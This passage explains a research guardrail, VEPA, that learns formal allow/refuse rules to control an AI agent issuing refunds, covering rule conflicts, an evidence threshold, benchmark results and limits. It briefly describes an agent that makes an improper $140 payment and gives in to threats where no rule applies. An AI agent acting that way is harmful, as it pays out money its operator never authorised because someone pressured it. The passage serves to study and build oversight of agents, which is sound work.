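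7. **Wait for evidence.** A rule from the selected set takes effect only after enough labeled cases support it, and loses its authority if later cases count against it.

Two rules conflict if they give opposite decisions and at least one possible action satisfies the conditions of both. In symbols, rules r and r′ conflict when:

d(r) ≠ d(r′) and Scope(r) ∩ Scope(r′) ≠ ∅

Here d is a rule's decision and Scope is the set of actions it covers. The rule "refuse refunds above $100 without a code" conflicts with "allow refunds to returning customers" because a returning customer might ask for $140 without a code. The program can find this conflict before such a request occurs because it checks every combination of field values.

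A regression is a case that the old rules decided correctly and the new ones get wrong. For example, the old rules might allow a $200 refund with a valid code. A new rule, "Refuse all refunds above $100", would stop the bad $140 payment but also refuse the $200 one. VEPA never accepts a conflict, but it may accept some regressions to repair other failures.

The evidence requirement works by estimating how often a rule is wrong. If s labeled cases support the rule and c contradict it, Nguyen and colleagues describe its unknown error rate with this distribution:

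error rate ~ Beta(1 + c, 1 + s)

In their experiments, a rule takes effect once the median of this distribution is at most 5%. With s supporting cases and no contradictions, the median is 1 − 0.5^(1/(s + 1)), which is 5.2% for 12 cases and 4.8% for 13. A rule therefore needs 13 supporting cases when there are no contradictions, about 32 when there is one, and about 51 when there are two.

### How well VEPA worked

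The researchers tested VEPA on recorded agent actions from three collections of safety and security problems. The table shows the results for the collections mixed together. F1 combines false alarms and missed cases into one score, where 1 is perfect. It is averaged over "allow" and "refuse" decisions. The last column shows how often a method got cases wrong that it had previously decided correctly.

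| Method | F1 | Correct decisions lost |
|---|---|---|
| VEPA | 0.86 | 3.8% |
| LiSA (safety notes in ordinary language) | 0.80 | 8.5% |
| RIPPER (traditional rule learning) | 0.79 | 12.7% |
| AGrail (a checklist in ordinary language) | 0.78 | 7.5% |
| Hoeffding Tree (a traditional decision tree) | 0.76 | 6.6% |

LiSA and AGrail resemble the agents that store lessons in memory, because a language model has to interpret their notes each time. VEPA's advantage suggests that formal rules preserve earlier lessons better. However, the F1 scores cover only actions that one of VEPA's active rules applied to. In separate tests on the three collections, those rules eventually covered about 80% to 89% of new actions. When a language model decided the remaining cases, the combined system still did better than the alternatives.

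VEPA also kept its lead when the researchers made 10% of the feedback wrong, scoring 0.81 compared with 0.77 for AGrail and 0.76 for LiSA. Removing the program that checks proposals lowered F1 by 0.13, compared with 0.03 for removing the evidence requirement. That comparison counted every uncovered action as a mistake, which penalizes a system for waiting before it activates a rule.

### What the checks can't guarantee

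A set of rules can be free of conflicts and still be wrong. Suppose the retailer's only gift-card refunds on record are 13 that broke the real norm. The rule "Refuse gift-card refunds" would then conflict with no other rule, overturn no earlier correct decision and have enough support to take effect. The retailer should therefore include legitimate gift-card refunds in the feedback instead of waiting for them to turn up.

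The evidence requirement is also weaker than it sounds. Because the requirement uses the median, a rule with 13 supporting cases may still have almost an even chance of being wrong more than 5% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 58 supporting cases with no contradictions. The cases used to infer a rule can also count as support for it, which makes the rule look more reliable than it is. Nguyen and colleagues suggest counting only later cases as a stricter option, though this would take longer.

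Waiting to enforce a rule is risky when a single failure could be disastrous. The thresholds are adjustable, so a retailer could let a rule that refuses payments take effect sooner than one that allows them, but it would then wrongly refuse more refunds. Learning from failures also doesn't protect against a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet, unless an existing rule or the fallback model happens to catch it.

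A correct rule can still give the wrong result if the record it is applied to is wrong. The language model that fills in the fields might record a customer's claim to have approval as an actual code, and the guardrail would then allow the refund every time it received that record. The fields are also fixed in advance, so if none of them records whether a refund has a code, VEPA can't express the retailer's norm, however many examples it is given.

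A working guardrail could stop the $140 payment even if nobody knew why the agent tried to make it, which is an advantage when explanations are unreliable. But the agent would still give in to threats wherever no rule applied.
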